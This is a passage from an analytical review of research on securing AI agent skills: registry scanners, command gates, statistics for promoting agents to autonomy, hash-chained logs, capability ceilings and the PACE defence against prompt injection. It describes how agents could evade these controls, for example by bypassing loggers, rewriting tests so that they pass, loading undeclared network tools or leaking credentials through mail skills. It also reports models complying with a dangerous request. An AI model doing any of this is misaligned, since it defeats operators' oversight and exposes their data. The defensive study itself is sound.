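That last figure somewhat exaggerates the disagreement. SkillSpector flagged nearly half the registry and the static analyser about one skill in fifteen, so their overlap could not have exceeded 13.5 percent even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill the analyser did. By Koc and colleagues' counts, it flagged 79 percent of them. Still, the scanners plainly look for different things. Of the 206 skills that the registry rated malicious, VirusTotal flagged 72.8 percent and SkillSpector 6.8 percent. Of those rated suspicious, VirusTotal flagged 12.7 percent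 and SkillSpector 75.3 percent.

No simple rule for combining the three scanners' results works well. Blocking every skill that any scanner flagged would remove 53 percent of the registry, while blocking only those that all three flagged would remove less than one percent. No scanner flagged 50 of the 206 malicious skills, which the registry identified from their origin and moderation history.

Koc and colleagues, who work for OpenClaw and NVIDIA, don't claim to measure accuracy. The ratings come from a language model, not human reviewers, so a clean rating means only that the process found no sufficient objection.

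Static analysis of programs has a more basic limit, because no analyser can work out in finite time everything that arbitrary code will do. A skill that claims to analyse data might, for example, contain code that scans the network. *AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) proposes an operating system in which a new skill must declare the data, network access and tools it needs. An analyser looks for forbidden interfaces and undeclared effects, and the skill must then pass tests before the system signs and registers it. Because analysis can miss harmful code, the system would also reject any call the analyser doesn't recognise and make high-risk agents use a restricted language. The design is conceptual, so the paper has no figures for how many useful skills this would exclude.

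### Clean skills with forbidden instructions

An operator can have good reason to refuse a skill even when a scanner correctly finds it harmless. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) measured how often this happens on ClawHub. Their company, Pheo Inc., develops and sells the tool they used, and they didn't compare it with a competitor's.

The tool intercepts an agent's commands and assigns each one to one of 33 consequence classes, such as reading credentials or running code from the internet. It then allows the command, holds it for a person to review, or blocks it. The decision doesn't involve a language model and adds about 67 milliseconds to a call.

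Taneja and Weber first ran the classifier on the documentation of 66,192 skill versions from Koc and colleagues' published dataset. All three scanners and the registry's final rating had cleared 29,257 of them. Of these cleared versions, 705 instruct the agent to do something that many operators forbid, and 658 of the 705 tell it to download and run code. Taneja and Weber base their claim about what operators forbid on two published security standards, not on a survey of operators. One standard requires organisations to block unauthorised scripts, and the other restricts installing software of unknown origin.

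One publisher accounts for 506 of the 705 skills because it repeats the same installation command across its catalogue. The other 199 come from 134 publishers, so the practice is still fairly widespread.

In a hand check of 100 of these skills, the classifier was right about 92, none of which showed signs of malicious intent. A single rater did the check, on the company's own product. The classifier also reads only code blocks in the documentation, so it will have missed skills that give the same instructions in prose.

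Whether to admit a skill depends on the operator's rules and on the machine where the skill will run, so one rating from the registry can't suit every operator. A small startup might accept an ordinary installer from a known company, while a bank might forbid its agents to run any downloaded script.

### What the agent runs

Scanners examine a skill's documentation, but the agent writes its own commands. Taneja and Weber gave Claude Sonnet 5 the documentation for 39 skills in a sandbox and recorded 144 commands. Only two appeared word for word in the documentation. More importantly, 50 commands (34.7 percent) belonged to a consequence class that appeared nowhere in the documentation's code.

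All 50 were in the general class for ordinary shell commands, which is also where the classifier puts anything it doesn't recognise. Taneja and Weber saw no case in which the agent did something more severe than the documentation described. The experiment is good evidence that a list of documented commands won't match what an agent runs, but weak evidence that the difference is dangerous.

Taneja and Weber then tried a live agent on cleared skills that document an action the gate never allows unattended. Of the 53 skills for which the agent issued any command, it attempted such an action with 23, and the gate stopped it every time. Twenty-three successes are consistent with a true blocking rate as low as 85 percent. The gate's own classifier apparently also determined which commands counted as attempts, so a dangerous command that it misread would not have been counted as a failure. In an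 earlier run, the agent attempted such an action with only 4 of 54 skills. They think this was mainly because the agent's commands didn't execute, so it never reached the installation step.

None of these experiments included an attacker. The classifier resolved 52 percent of the commands in Taneja and Weber's benchmark, which were rewritten to have the same effect. Taneja and Weber say that nobody should rely on the classifier against someone who knows how it works.

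### Who ran the tests

Koc and colleagues think that running a skill in a sandbox and watching its tool calls gives the most accurate signal of risk, but takes too many resources to do easily for a whole registry. The value of such a test also depends on who ran it.

*AgentStripes* (2026), a scheme for grading AI agents, ranks test evidence by independence. From lowest to highest, its levels are results from the developer's own runs, developer's tests that anyone can repeat, tests by a separate assessor, and tests by a third party independent of both developer and assessor. Metere's published test suite would presumably reach the second level. Taneja and Weber's documentation study might too, since anyone can download the program and rerun it, although its source code is closed.

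AgentStripes also requires at least five repetitions of every scenario, and the agent must pass every time. This catches frequent failures, but five passes are weak evidence that rare ones are absent. An agent that fails 45 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of passing five times in a row.

### A record of approved actions

Real work produces many more trials than a test suite. In the live experiment with 53 skills, the gate interrupted the agent 170 times, about three times per skill. Allowing ordinary shell commands without approval would have removed 145 of those interruptions. An operator who gets this many requests will want to know when it is safe to stop reviewing them. If the reviews never stop, people may start approving requests without reading them.

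Systems in use start with limited permissions. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes an agent for scientific computing that can edit files in the user's own directories, but needs approval for every workflow it submits. Before letting it resubmit a repaired workflow alone, the developers want evidence that it does this reliably without human correction.

The amount of evidence required for admission is often a guess. One rule promotes an agent once people approve about 95 percent of its actions unchanged. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) traces this rule to a single practitioner's article, which states the threshold without basing it on measurements. A percentage also means little without the number of trials. An agent with 19 unchanged approvals out of 20 meets the threshold, but the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its true failure rate is about 22 percent.

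Taneja and Weber's gate counts approvals separately for each combination of a resource and a class of action. By default, ten approvals in a row end the review, and a rejection resets the count. They argue that ten is far too few and derive a replacement, though the product still ships with ten.

Suppose an agent fails with probability *p* on each action, independently of the others. The chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that *n* clean trials can't rule out with 95 percent confidence, set this chance equal to 0.05 and solve for *p*:

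```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
        p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)
```

With ten trials, *p* is 25.9 percent. An agent that fails a quarter of the time would get through ten trials without a failure about once in eighteen attempts, which is too often to rule out such an agent. The 25.9 percent is not the chance that the next action will fail, because the agent may be flawless and ten trials are too few to tell.

Turning the formula around gives the number of clean trials that an operator needs for a chosen limit.

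| Highest failure rate still possible | Clean trials needed | Average trials before the gate promotes an agent with exactly this failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25.9% | 10 | 73 |
| 10% | 29 | 202 |
| 5% | 59 | 392 |
| 2% | 149 | 965 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,919 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 3,807 |

Taneja and Weber present averages like those in the last column as the amount of human review that autonomy requires, since a person has to review every one of those actions. The averages also show a flaw in the promotion rule. The formula assumes a number of trials fixed in advance, but the gate restarts its count after each failure until a clean run is long enough. Any agent that sometimes succeeds will eventually produce such a run. With a threshold of 59 consecutive successes, which should exclude failure rates above 5 percent, an agent that fails 10 percent of the time would be promoted after about 5,000 actions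 on average. A rule that kept earlier failures in the calculation would avoid this. Taneja and Weber mention such a rule as a way to reduce the number of reviews, but prefer the simple count because an auditor can easily replay it.

For 13 of the 33 classes, including running remote code and deleting a repository, review continues regardless of the record. This works like an effect ceiling, a set of permitted effects that later evidence can't enlarge.

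### A thousand actions without review

Even a low failure rate per action makes failure likely over many actions. An agent that fails on 0.5 percent of its actions will fail five times on average in 1,000 unreviewed actions. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3 percent.

It may be reasonable to accept five badly worded documentation edits to avoid reviewing a thousand, but probably not five wrong payments. Taneja and Weber recommend that operators start from the number of failures they can tolerate over a period and work backwards. For a 95 percent chance of no failure in 1,000 actions, the failure rate must be about 0.005 percent, and ruling out anything higher takes roughly 58,400 trials without a failure. Few operators will collect that many for one kind of action, so a track record alone can't justify such a grant. They would have to limit the damage from each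 failure instead, for example with a spending cap.

### When the trials are not what they seem

These calculations assume that trials are independent and that future work resembles past work. Suppose an agent makes 600 clean edits in 20 sessions, but within each session it either gets everything right or repeats the same mistake throughout. The operator then has only 20 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 13.9 percent, not 0.5 percent. Real sessions will usually fall between this case and full independence. A clean record from ordinary work also reveals little about behaviour under attack, because an attacker chooses the input.

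The 5 percent chance of error applies separately to each combination of resource and action. Taneja and Weber calculate that an operator with 100 combinations should expect about five wrong promotions and has a 99.4 percent chance of at least one. These figures are a worst case in one respect, because they assume that the agent's failure rate is exactly at the limit for every combination. If it fails much less often, there may be no wrong promotions. An operator who wants 95 percent confidence in all 100 together can divide the 5 percent equally among them, which raises the number of clean trials needed per combination for a 0.5 percent limit from 598 to 1,517.

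The most serious difficulty is that the record measures the reviewer as well as the agent. Each trial is an action that a person approved, but a promoted agent acts without that approval. Taneja and Weber know of no way to work out from the approvals alone how often the agent would fail without review.

As a rough example, if 5 percent of an agent's proposals are bad and the reviewer catches one bad proposal in ten, the reviewer will reject only 0.5 percent of all proposals. So 598 approvals in a row may rule out a rejection rate above 0.5 percent while leaving a true failure rate of 5 percent possible. If the reviewer approves everything, the record contains no information about the agent. A good reviewer can also mislead the operator by correcting the agent's proposals before approving them.

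Operators can reduce this problem by checking results independently of the approval. The system in *Learning by Doing* (2026), which builds skills from an agent's past work, counts a use of a skill as a trial only if strong verification establishes that it succeeded or failed. The agent's own report doesn't qualify. An operator could also add known bad proposals to the review queue and measure how many the reviewer catches.

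### Watching a promoted agent

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that maintain computer services, recommends repeated shadow and canary runs before a promotion. In a shadow run, the agent proposes actions but nothing carries them out. In a canary run, it acts on a small part of the live system. Shadow runs help with the reviewer problem if a person handles the same incident without seeing the agent's proposal, because the operator can then compare the proposal with what the person did.

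Telemetry, the stream of measurements from a running system, can also justify demotion. The survey proposes returning an agent to shadow mode if its unsupported actions increase or if telemetry coverage changes. Coverage matters because when a failing server stops sending data, the number of reported errors drops, and the agent may appear to be doing better. *Soei* (2026) proposes a similar rule for coding agents, which would automatically lose a level of autonomy if, for example, a model upgrade made their results worse.

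A demotion must also apply to actions that have already been approved, such as a trading order waiting in a queue. Shajari's system handles this with a revocation epoch, which increases whenever new evidence changes the agent's authority, even if nobody has revoked anything.

### What a tamper-evident log can miss

Track records and telemetry both depend on logs. Many systems make a log tamper-evident with a hash chain, in which each entry includes a short digest of the previous one. If someone later alters or removes an entry in the middle, the digests no longer match. Taneja and Weber's gate uses a hash chain and also authenticates each entry with a key the operator holds. Metere claims that his system's chain lets an auditor detect any removal or back-dating.

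But a hash chain protects only the entries written to it. If an agent bypasses the logger, its action leaves no entry, and the entries before and after it still link correctly. This could easily happen with Taneja and Weber's gate, which runs on the agent's own machine. They acknowledge that an agent with shell access could change the configuration that starts the gate. Someone could also cut entries off the end of the chain, and the shorter chain would still verify unless an outside party had kept a copy of the latest digest.

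*An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) lists what each of these mechanisms can show. A hash shows that a record hasn't changed since someone computed the hash, and a signature shows which key signed it. Publishing the digest with an outside service shows that the record existed by a certain time. None of them shows that the record is true or that the log is complete. A compromised logger can write a false entry with a false time and then protect it with all three mechanisms, so Metere's claim about back-dating holds only if the logger has not been compromised.

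Brömme proposes looking for missing entries by measuring a log's coverage. Coverage is *M*/*N*, where *N* is the number of events the log should contain and *M* is the number of those for which it has a valid entry. Suppose the rules require a log entry for every privileged call, and the cloud provider's records show 40 such calls. If the log has valid entries for 38, coverage is 95 percent, and somebody should investigate the other two.

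*N* must come from a source other than the log. If the operator counted only the calls in the log, the result would be 38 out of 38, and the missing calls would be left out. The cloud provider's records are a good source because the agent can't easily prevent the provider from making them. But they cover only that provider, so a call to another service with a key the agent found on disk would appear in neither count.

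## What admission evidence cannot establish

Even a complete log covers only what an agent has already done. An operator who admits a skill must judge what will happen when a model follows the skill's instructions in a context nobody has seen. In *PACE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that some kinds of review, however careful, can't justify switching off the runtime checks on such a skill.

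### Two mail skills with the same code

One example is a skill for sending mail. Its code always calls `send_email(body)`, and its instructions tell the model how to write the body. In a safe variant, the instructions give a fixed template, while in a leaking variant they tell the model to copy a login credential from its context into the body. The code and interface are identical, so an analyser that reads only those will reach the same verdict on both variants.

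Suppose the operator wants to skip the runtime checks on emails from skills that pass review. Li and colleagues call the component that makes this decision a gate. A gate is sound if it drops the checks only where the emails would reveal almost nothing about any secret in the agent's context. To test this, imagine running the agent with one secret and then with another, and comparing what it sends:

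```
d(O(s₀), O(s₁)) ≤ δ
```

Here O(s) is the probability distribution of the emails when the context contains the secret s, and δ is a small limit chosen in advance. The distance d is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. With δ = 0.01, switching from one secret to the other can change the probability of any pattern in the emails by at most one percentage point. The inequality must hold for every context and every pair of secrets.

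The argument has four premises:

1. The gate decides from the review's verdict alone, so two skills with the same verdict get the same decision.
2. The review gives the same verdict to a safe variant and a leaking one.
3. An attacker can create a context in which the leaking variant breaks the limit if nothing checks its emails, even with all other checks in place.
4. The gate is sound, so it never drops the checks on a skill that can break the limit.

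If the gate dropped the checks for the safe variant, it would also have to drop them for the leaking one, which could then reveal more than the limit allows. A sound gate must therefore keep the checks on both. The operator can still admit both variants and check every email.

The proof is short and, like Tran-Truong and colleagues' proof about code-review comments, depends mostly on the assumption that a safe case and a harmful one look the same. That is easy to accept for a review of code alone, but anyone who read both sets of instructions in the mail example would notice the difference. For a review that includes the instructions, the second premise holds only if the attacker can reword them so that their meaning changes and the verdict doesn't. Li and colleagues don't claim that this works against every reviewer, but they point out that a reviewer of such a skill relies on the same attacker-written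 text that the agent will follow.

### Evidence that tells them apart

The theorem doesn't apply when the evidence separates the two variants. An analysis of the agent's whole behaviour might separate them if it covered both how the model writes the body and what the code does with it.

Li and colleagues also prove that a gate can safely drop the checks when neither the code's output nor the inputs the model gives the code depend on the secret. A library call whose arguments are fixed in the code can meet both conditions. The mail skill fails the second because the model writes the message body after reading everything in its context. Some skills fall under neither result, so the theorem doesn't show that every skill needs permanent checks.

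The theorem does not cover a trusted publisher's signature, because a signature replaces reasoning about the skill with trust in the signer. Metere's clearance assertions are evidence of this kind. An operator may reasonably accept them, but the signer presumably had the same difficulty examining the skill.

### What becomes known just before the call

Immediately before the email is sent, a broker can still stop the call, and it can see information that was not available at admission: the actual body, the data the agent has already read, and the user's authenticated request.

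Li and colleagues' system, PACE, makes two checks at this point. The path check keeps a graph of where data came from and where it went. If protected or untrusted data could reach a harmful effect, the check looks for the least disruptive way to break the connection. It could remove one argument from the call, but this is safe only if neither the altered call nor the fact that the agent made it reveals anything about that argument. That is rarely a safe assumption for a call the model chose to make, so PACE usually blocks the whole call.

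The effect check compares what the call would do against a capability that PACE derives from the user's authenticated request. The capability limits the purpose, resources, arguments, budget, lifetime and further delegation, and nothing the model writes can widen those limits.

PACE's guarantee that harmful data paths stay cut doesn't cover the system as tested. The proofs apply to a version in which any call that goes ahead must pass both the path check and the effect check in its final form. All the experiments used a more permissive version, which can release a call that the path check blocked if the effect check authorises it, and can apply repairs declared in advance without checking the repaired call.

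Li and colleagues ran that system on eight public benchmarks with three models. The table gives attack success rates for four of the benchmarks, with and without PACE, using the most successful group of attacks in each case.

| Benchmark | Qwen-3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | gpt-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 48.0% / 0.0% | 99.8% / 5.1% | 100.0% / 8.1% |
| ASB | 88.5% / 0.4% | 74.1% / 10.5% | 81.1% / 8.8% |
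| MCPTox | 32.5% / 0.0% | 56.5% / 2.6% | 86.9% / 2.7% |
| InjecAgent, enhanced attacks | 79.1% / 0.0% | 52.3% / 3.1% | 50.5% / 30.8% |

Across all eight benchmarks, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons with other defences and tied for the lowest in 14. On the full benchmarks, it reduced the agents' task scores by less than three percentage points. These are strong results, but gpt-5.6-luna remained fairly vulnerable to the enhanced InjecAgent attacks.

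In a further test, a language model rewrote the attacks in response to PACE's refusals, with up to 50 attempts at each of 30 targets. It reached 21 targets when the agent had no defence and none when PACE was running. With only 30 targets, the true success rate against PACE could still be as high as 11.4 percent. More importantly, Li and colleagues chose only targets that the user's request didn't authorise. When they examined all 629 combinations of task and attack in AgentDojo, the attacker's call failed the authorisation test in 375. Some other check would have to stop the call in the remaining 254, and the adaptive test didn't cover those cases.

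Li and colleagues also ran all eight combinations of PACE's three components on 1,167 cases with Qwen. On AgentDojo, the path check alone stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 13.6 percent of its tasks, compared with 76.8 percent when undefended. The effect check alone also stopped every attack, and the agent completed 64.6 percent of its tasks. The effect check seems to provide most of the security. On MCPTox, however, the refusal rate with the effect check alone was 99.3 percent, and it fell to 1.6 percent when they added the third component, which adapts calls at the point of execution.

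The reduction in completed tasks may vary widely with the type of work. The full system cut the completion rate from 66.7 to 33.3 percent on the 60 cases from the AgentDyn benchmark in this experiment, but by less than three points on the whole benchmark.

PACE also can't recognise a protected value that has been paraphrased or translated, though it can recognise the original and common encodings such as base64. If the leaking mail skill told the model to describe the credential in words, the path check might miss the leak. The effect check could still stop the email if the user hadn't authorised the recipient.

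### Authority that evidence can change

A runtime check must compare each call with a current grant, and an operator may want to expand that grant as the agent proves reliable. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) sets out how far the grant may expand. It covers long-running agents that change as they work by storing memories, learning skills or adding tools. The user approved an earlier version of the agent, and the current one may be able to do things the user never considered.

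In one scheme, a grant fixes three things when the user issues it. The effect ceiling, B, is the set of all effects that the grant can ever permit. The initial active authority is the part of B that the agent can use immediately. The transition envelope lists the kinds of change after which the grant remains valid.

The software that runs the agent can later propose a different active authority. The monitor, which does the broker's job here, keeps only the part that lies within the ceiling:

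```
P = P_proposed ∩ B
```

The monitor always accepts a proposal that only removes permissions. Any other proposal needs the evidence that the grant specifies. No evidence can change B. Only the user can replace it, by issuing a new grant.

The envelope works separately from the ceiling. If a change occurs that isn't on its list, the monitor suspends the grant before the next protected action, even if that action falls within B. Zhang and Zhang describe six kinds of change that may matter:

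- The agent gets a new model, or new instructions, skills or memories.
- It gets new tools or credentials, or an existing tool starts working differently.
- It delegates work to another agent.
- The task enters a new phase.
- Text from an untrusted source becomes a lasting instruction.
- Somebody alters the sandbox, the approval rules or another part of the enforcement.

Checking only for changes in the agent's tools would miss several of these. An agent that moves from testing code to publishing it may keep the same model and tools, but its mistakes now affect other people.

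### A coding agent earns a push

Take a coding agent whose ceiling allows it to edit one repository, run the tests and push its work to a development branch, a shared copy that isn't yet in use. The main branch, from which the company builds its product, is outside the ceiling. The grant accepts passing tests as evidence for activating the push, and its envelope allows new memories but not new network tools.

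| Event | Active authority afterwards | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The user issues the grant | Edit and test | The grant starts below its ceiling |
| The agent tries to push to the development branch | Edit and test; the monitor refuses the push | The push is within the ceiling but not yet active |
| The tests pass | Edit, test and push to the development branch | The grant accepts this evidence |
| After 1,000 pushes without a fault, the software proposes access to the main branch | Edit, test and push to the development branch | The main branch is outside the ceiling, so the intersection removes it |
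| The agent installs a tool that can use the network | None; the monitor suspends the grant | New network tools are not in the envelope |

A thousand faultless pushes would support a fairly low bound on the agent's failure rate, but the user never agreed to let it change the main branch on that basis. Suspending the grant also stops the agent from editing files, which it could do safely an hour earlier. With the new tool, however, an ordinary test run could send the company's code to an outside server. The user can examine the tool and, if it is acceptable, issue a new grant.

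### Why the agent cannot outgrow the ceiling

Zhang and Zhang prove a non-amplification theorem. However much the agent changes, every protected effect it causes lies within some ceiling that a user issued. The theorem has four premises:

- Complete mediation. If the coding agent found a key and pushed directly, the theorem would not cover that push.
- Sound requests. An action does nothing beyond what the monitor understood it to be asking for.
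- Containment. All active authority lies within a ceiling that a user issued, including any authority passed to a helper agent. The intersection ensures this for the coding agent, and attenuation ensures it for its helpers.
- Monitor integrity. The agent can't alter the monitor or its records. If its permission to edit files extended to the file containing the approval rules, it could rewrite its own ceiling.

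The proof starts with a single action, whose effects lie within its request because requests are sound. The request lies within the active authority, because the monitor would otherwise have refused it. The active authority lies within the ceiling, by containment. Complete mediation means that every protected effect comes from such an action, so all protected effects lie within the ceiling.

Sound requests are probably the hardest premise to satisfy. In Zhang and Zhang's own counterexample, a coding agent's software loads a network tool without informing the monitor. The agent then asks to run the tests, which are configured to send their output to an outside server. The monitor receives a request for a local test and admits it. The agent can repeat this indefinitely, and the monitor applies its rules correctly each time. The suspension in the example above therefore depends on the monitor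 detecting the new tool.

The theorem's usefulness also depends on the ceiling, B. If B permits everything, the theorem is true but worthless. Zhang and Zhang offer no general method for choosing B and haven't tested the scheme. A carefully chosen envelope can still miss a dangerous combination of changes, such as a new software package and a new setting that are each permitted but together open a network connection.

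### Evidence the agent can produce for itself

The coding agent can edit the repository, which normally contains the tests. A hijacked agent can replace a failing test with one that always passes to activate the push. Running the tests on a separate server wouldn't help if the server used the agent's version of them.

Zhang and Zhang describe how to find the worst case under any such rule. They start with the initial authority and determine what evidence the agent could produce by using it. They then add any authority that evidence would unlock, and repeat until nothing new appears. For the coding agent, one round reaches the authority ceiling. So against an attacker, a grant that starts with only editing and testing has the same guaranteed limit as one that includes pushing from the start.

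The rule is still useful, because most failures don't involve an attacker. An honest agent that has broken the program can't push until the tests pass. The user also gets fewer approval requests than if each push needed one. Zhang and Zhang therefore regard such evidence as a way to improve reliability. It doesn't have to withstand an attacker, because forged evidence can at most activate authority that the user has already accepted.

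For a tighter limit, the grant must require something the agent can't produce. The company could keep tests outside the repository and have an independent service run them, or it could require a person's signature. Every route to the push must have this requirement, since an attacker will use any route that doesn't.

The same reasoning applies to schemes that promote an agent through levels of autonomy as its record improves. If the agent can produce the record itself, the guaranteed limit on its permissions is the highest level it could reach, whatever its current level. Removing permissions the agent hasn't used recently reduces the damage from accidents, but it doesn't lower that limit, because the agent can earn them back the same way.

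### A ceiling that only comes down

Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model* proposes a stricter rule, under which no evidence can widen a task's authority once the task has begun. The proposal, which Cloudflare published, describes an architecture but reports no tests.

Someone first writes a template of permissions for a type of task. Each time a task of that type starts, the system keeps only the template permissions held by both the agent service and the person or service that requested the task, then applies the data owner's rules. The result is the ceiling on that run's authority.

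If many successful runs never used a permission, the system may propose removing it from the template. If the system keeps refusing an action and the work keeps failing, it may propose adding a permission, provided that the task definition and the resource owner support this. A person decides, and any change applies only to future tasks. Silverlock calls for this human decision because evidence from past runs can mislead. An attacker can repeat a forbidden action until it looks routine, and an unused permission may be needed for a rare recovery.

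During a task, an agent's authority can only shrink. In Silverlock's example, an agent compares a payment processor's report with two ledgers and posts a summary to the finance team. Its ceiling also lets it contact the processor's support desk. When the report arrives, the system withholds it from the model and cuts off access to the processor and its support desk. The agent receives the report only after every enforcement point has confirmed the change. The agent then reads a note in one of the ledgers with an instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The system blocks this, although it would have allowed contact with the support desk before the report arrived.

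Nobody can restore that permission during the task, not even someone authorized to approve it. The agent can still post its summary, but only as a status and numerical totals in a fixed format that doesn't allow free text.

The case for Zhang and Zhang's rule is strongest for long jobs. A coding agent that works for weeks may need to push code only after the tests pass. Under Silverlock's rule, it would have to hold the push permission from the start or begin a new task whenever it was ready to push. Earned authority protects better against early mistakes because the permission stays inactive until there is some reason to grant it.

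Silverlock's rule is easier to audit because the template shows the most a run could do. It is also safer once an agent has read something confidential. If good behaviour could reopen a path to the outside, a hijacked agent would only have to behave well for a while before sending the data. The drawback, as Silverlock acknowledges, is that the system will also refuse harmless actions.

A system could combine the two by letting evidence activate permissions until the agent reads protected data, and only removing permissions after that. Li and colleagues' theorem would still apply. The system should keep checking a skill's calls, however good its record, unless the evidence distinguishes the skill from a variant that leaks data.

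### Acceptable alone, risky together

The non-amplification theorem covers each effect separately, so an agent can stay within its ceiling and still cause harm by combining permitted effects. The agent in *Bounded Agents* does this when it mails out a confidential document. The same problem arises when an operator reviews skills separately and then installs them together.

*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this could happen among 1,520 skills from ClawHub. The study used text patterns to check each skill for eight kinds of access, such as reading files, using credentials or sending data over the network. It then defined ten forbidden combinations, such as reading files and sending data.

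On this test, 651 skills were acceptable alone. Of the 211,575 pairs they form, 47,075 (22.25 percent) had a forbidden combination. This count assumes that the agent can use both skills in one session with nothing to keep them apart.

Many of these warnings were false alarms. The text patterns were unreliable, and for file access they agreed with a language model's reading of the skills barely more often than chance. Wang and colleagues therefore sampled 200 warnings, each for one pair and one forbidden combination. Two language models rated them, and a person who could see both ratings made the final decision. Weighted by how common each combination was, an estimated 18.2 percent of the warnings described a real risk (95 percent confidence interval 11.3 to 27.4 percent).

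Since a pair can trigger several warnings, this isn't the share of risky pairs. Assuming that warnings for the same pair tend to be right or wrong together, Wang and colleagues estimate that about 4 percent of all pairs, or some 8,600, are risky. The person upheld the models' ratings in all 159 cases where the models agreed with each other. The models may have been accurate, or their ratings may have influenced the person.

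At these rates, an operator who installed 20 skills chosen at random from the 651 would have about 42 of the 190 pairs flagged, of which roughly eight would be truly risky. Wang and colleagues' install-time checker finds such pairs in less than a millisecond, but somebody would still have to sort through the warnings.

The same study also tested whether models would act on a risky combination of skills. Each model received the text of two skills that together let an agent download and run a program, along with an explicit request to do so. Each model had nine trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 issued the full sequence of commands in all nine, Claude Opus 4.7 issued only the download command in eight and refused in one, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in all nine.

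A control experiment with six other models suggests that the skills didn't cause this behaviour. The models complied with the same request in 17 of 18 trials with no skills installed, 12 with an unrelated pair and 11 with the risky pair. The experiment therefore measured the models' willingness to follow a dangerous request more than any effect of combining skills. In 27 separate trials with hidden instructions instead of an open request, no model attempted the forbidden action.

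These results don't show how often a risky pair of skills leads to harm in practice, but they do show that approving each skill separately doesn't establish that the collection is safe. Checking the whole collection at installation would help, although many useful agents need both file access and a network connection. The broker has to restrict those agents during the task, as Silverlock's design does when it closes outside connections before the agent sees protected data.

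## Connecting an admission decision to the broker

Once an operator has settled what evidence to demand and which effects to rule out, they still have to get each decision from the admission service to the broker. The agent usually carries it, although neither component trusts the agent. By the time the broker acts, somebody may have changed the system that the admission service examined.

An admission service and a broker are each of little use alone. He and Yu tested a configuration in which an admission service signed certificates, but no broker stood between the agent and the cloud to check them. This setup could not have stopped any change, and it added less than half a millisecond to each one. A broker alone would enforce a grant even if it was unwise.

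### From a proposal to a certificate

When the operations agent proposes opening port 443 to restore a failing service, a compiler in He and Yu's admission service first turns the proposal into an execution contract, a typed record with fixed fields. The contract names the operation (add an inbound rule), the target (a security group, which is a set of firewall rules attached to cloud servers), and the port and address range. It also gives the conditions that must hold before and after the change, and how to undo it. A proposal that the compiler can't put into this form goes no further.

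A collector then gathers evidence, which for the firewall includes the group's current rules, an incident ticket and telemetry that shows high latency. The service computes a digest of the evidence, and everyone who approves the change signs the contract and the digest together, so nobody can reuse the approval for a different change or for the same change under different evidence.

The amount of review depends largely on a consequence score:

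```
R(C) = αB + βP + γD + δI + ηU
```

The five terms rate what could go wrong with the contract C:

- B is the blast radius: the resources, services and network zones that the change affects.
- P is privilege expansion: any extra access that the change requires.
- D is data sensitivity: the risk of exposing personal or regulated data.
- I is irreversibility: the cost and difficulty of undoing the change.
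- U is uncertainty, which is high when telemetry is missing or the evidence is weak.

Security engineers choose the weights by replaying past incidents and comparing the results with expert judgement, favouring more review when uncertainty is high. Because the score is a sum, a narrow but irreversible change may score lower than a broad change that is easy to reverse. He and Yu partly address this by letting policy require stricter review for a whole class of actions, even when the score is low.

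The score and the policy together place each contract on one of six levels, which determines the approvals it needs, called its certification path. At level 0 the agent can only read, and at level 1 it drafts a change for a person to submit. Level 2 actions, such as restarting a service that stores no data, need an automatic policy check. Level 3 actions, such as rolling back a release, need votes from a panel of automated validators. Level 4 actions, such as firewall changes and log exports, need both those votes and signatures from human operators. The service always refuses level 5 actions, such as deleting audit logs.

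The port 443 rule scores 8.5, which puts it at level 4. He and Yu don't publish the weights or cutoffs, so the score only illustrates the method. The validators see the contract and the evidence, have no credentials, and sign their votes. A validator that specialises in security can veto the change by itself.

All five terms describe one contract at a time, so the score misses harmful combinations, such as opening a firewall and then exporting the logs. He and Yu themselves warn about such combinations.

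When the approvals are complete, the service signs the certificate. The admission paper and the broker paper define its contents differently.

| Content | Admission paper | Broker paper |
|---|---|---|
| The contract | Yes | Yes |
| The evidence | A digest | The recorded state itself |
| Score, level and certification path | Yes | Only a risk level, inside the contract |
| Signed approvals from validators and people | Yes | No |
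| The identity that will execute the change | Yes | No |
| Validity window, policy version and revocation epoch | Yes | Yes |
| Contract identifier, issuer and a single-use value (nonce) | No | Yes |
| The admission service's signature | Yes | Yes |

The broker in the second paper could not work with the certificate in the first, which contains a digest of the evidence but no nonce. A digest shows whether two sets of evidence are identical, but not how much a firewall has changed from its earlier state. Without a nonce, the broker can't detect a reused certificate. Anyone building both components would have to store the evidence where the broker can fetch it and add a nonce to the certificate, neither of which is hard. The broker's evaluation would not have exposed the mismatch, because it used ready-made certificates and left out the time that admission takes.

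### Two thousand five hundred decisions

To test the admission service, He and Yu assembled 500 contracts: 200 for cloud infrastructure, 150 for software deployment and 150 for data governance. Three systems and security engineers independently labelled each with the decision, certification path and safety outcome they expected, and settled disagreements by discussion and majority vote. A prototype written in Go then processed the whole set five times, for a total of 2,500 admission attempts. Everything ran on one workstation, with recorded or synthetic evidence and simulated clouds.

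The median decision took 1.84 milliseconds when a policy check was enough. With three validators, two of which had to agree, the median was 185 milliseconds, and 5 percent of decisions took more than 380. The firewall rule also needs signatures from people, so it would have to wait for them. Certificates averaged 3.4 kilobytes.

The prototype chose the same path as the engineers 96.8 percent of the time, and it sent 68.2 percent fewer requests to people than a queue where every request needs human approval. The first figure doesn't separate two different errors. Sending a harmless restart to a person wastes time, but sending a firewall change through the policy check alone means that no person reviews a change that most needs it.

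The prototype also admitted unsafe changes at a rate of 0.4 percent. If this is a share of all attempts, it equals ten admissions, which is the total if the same two contracts were admitted in every run. Repeated runs of the same contracts reveal little about new ones, so it is safer to count two failures in 500 contracts. The true rate could then be as high as about 1.3 percent at 95 percent confidence, assuming that real proposals resemble the test set. Even at 0.4 percent, a service that handles 1,000 proposals would sign about four bad certificates, and the broker would carry out all four changes if its own checks passed.

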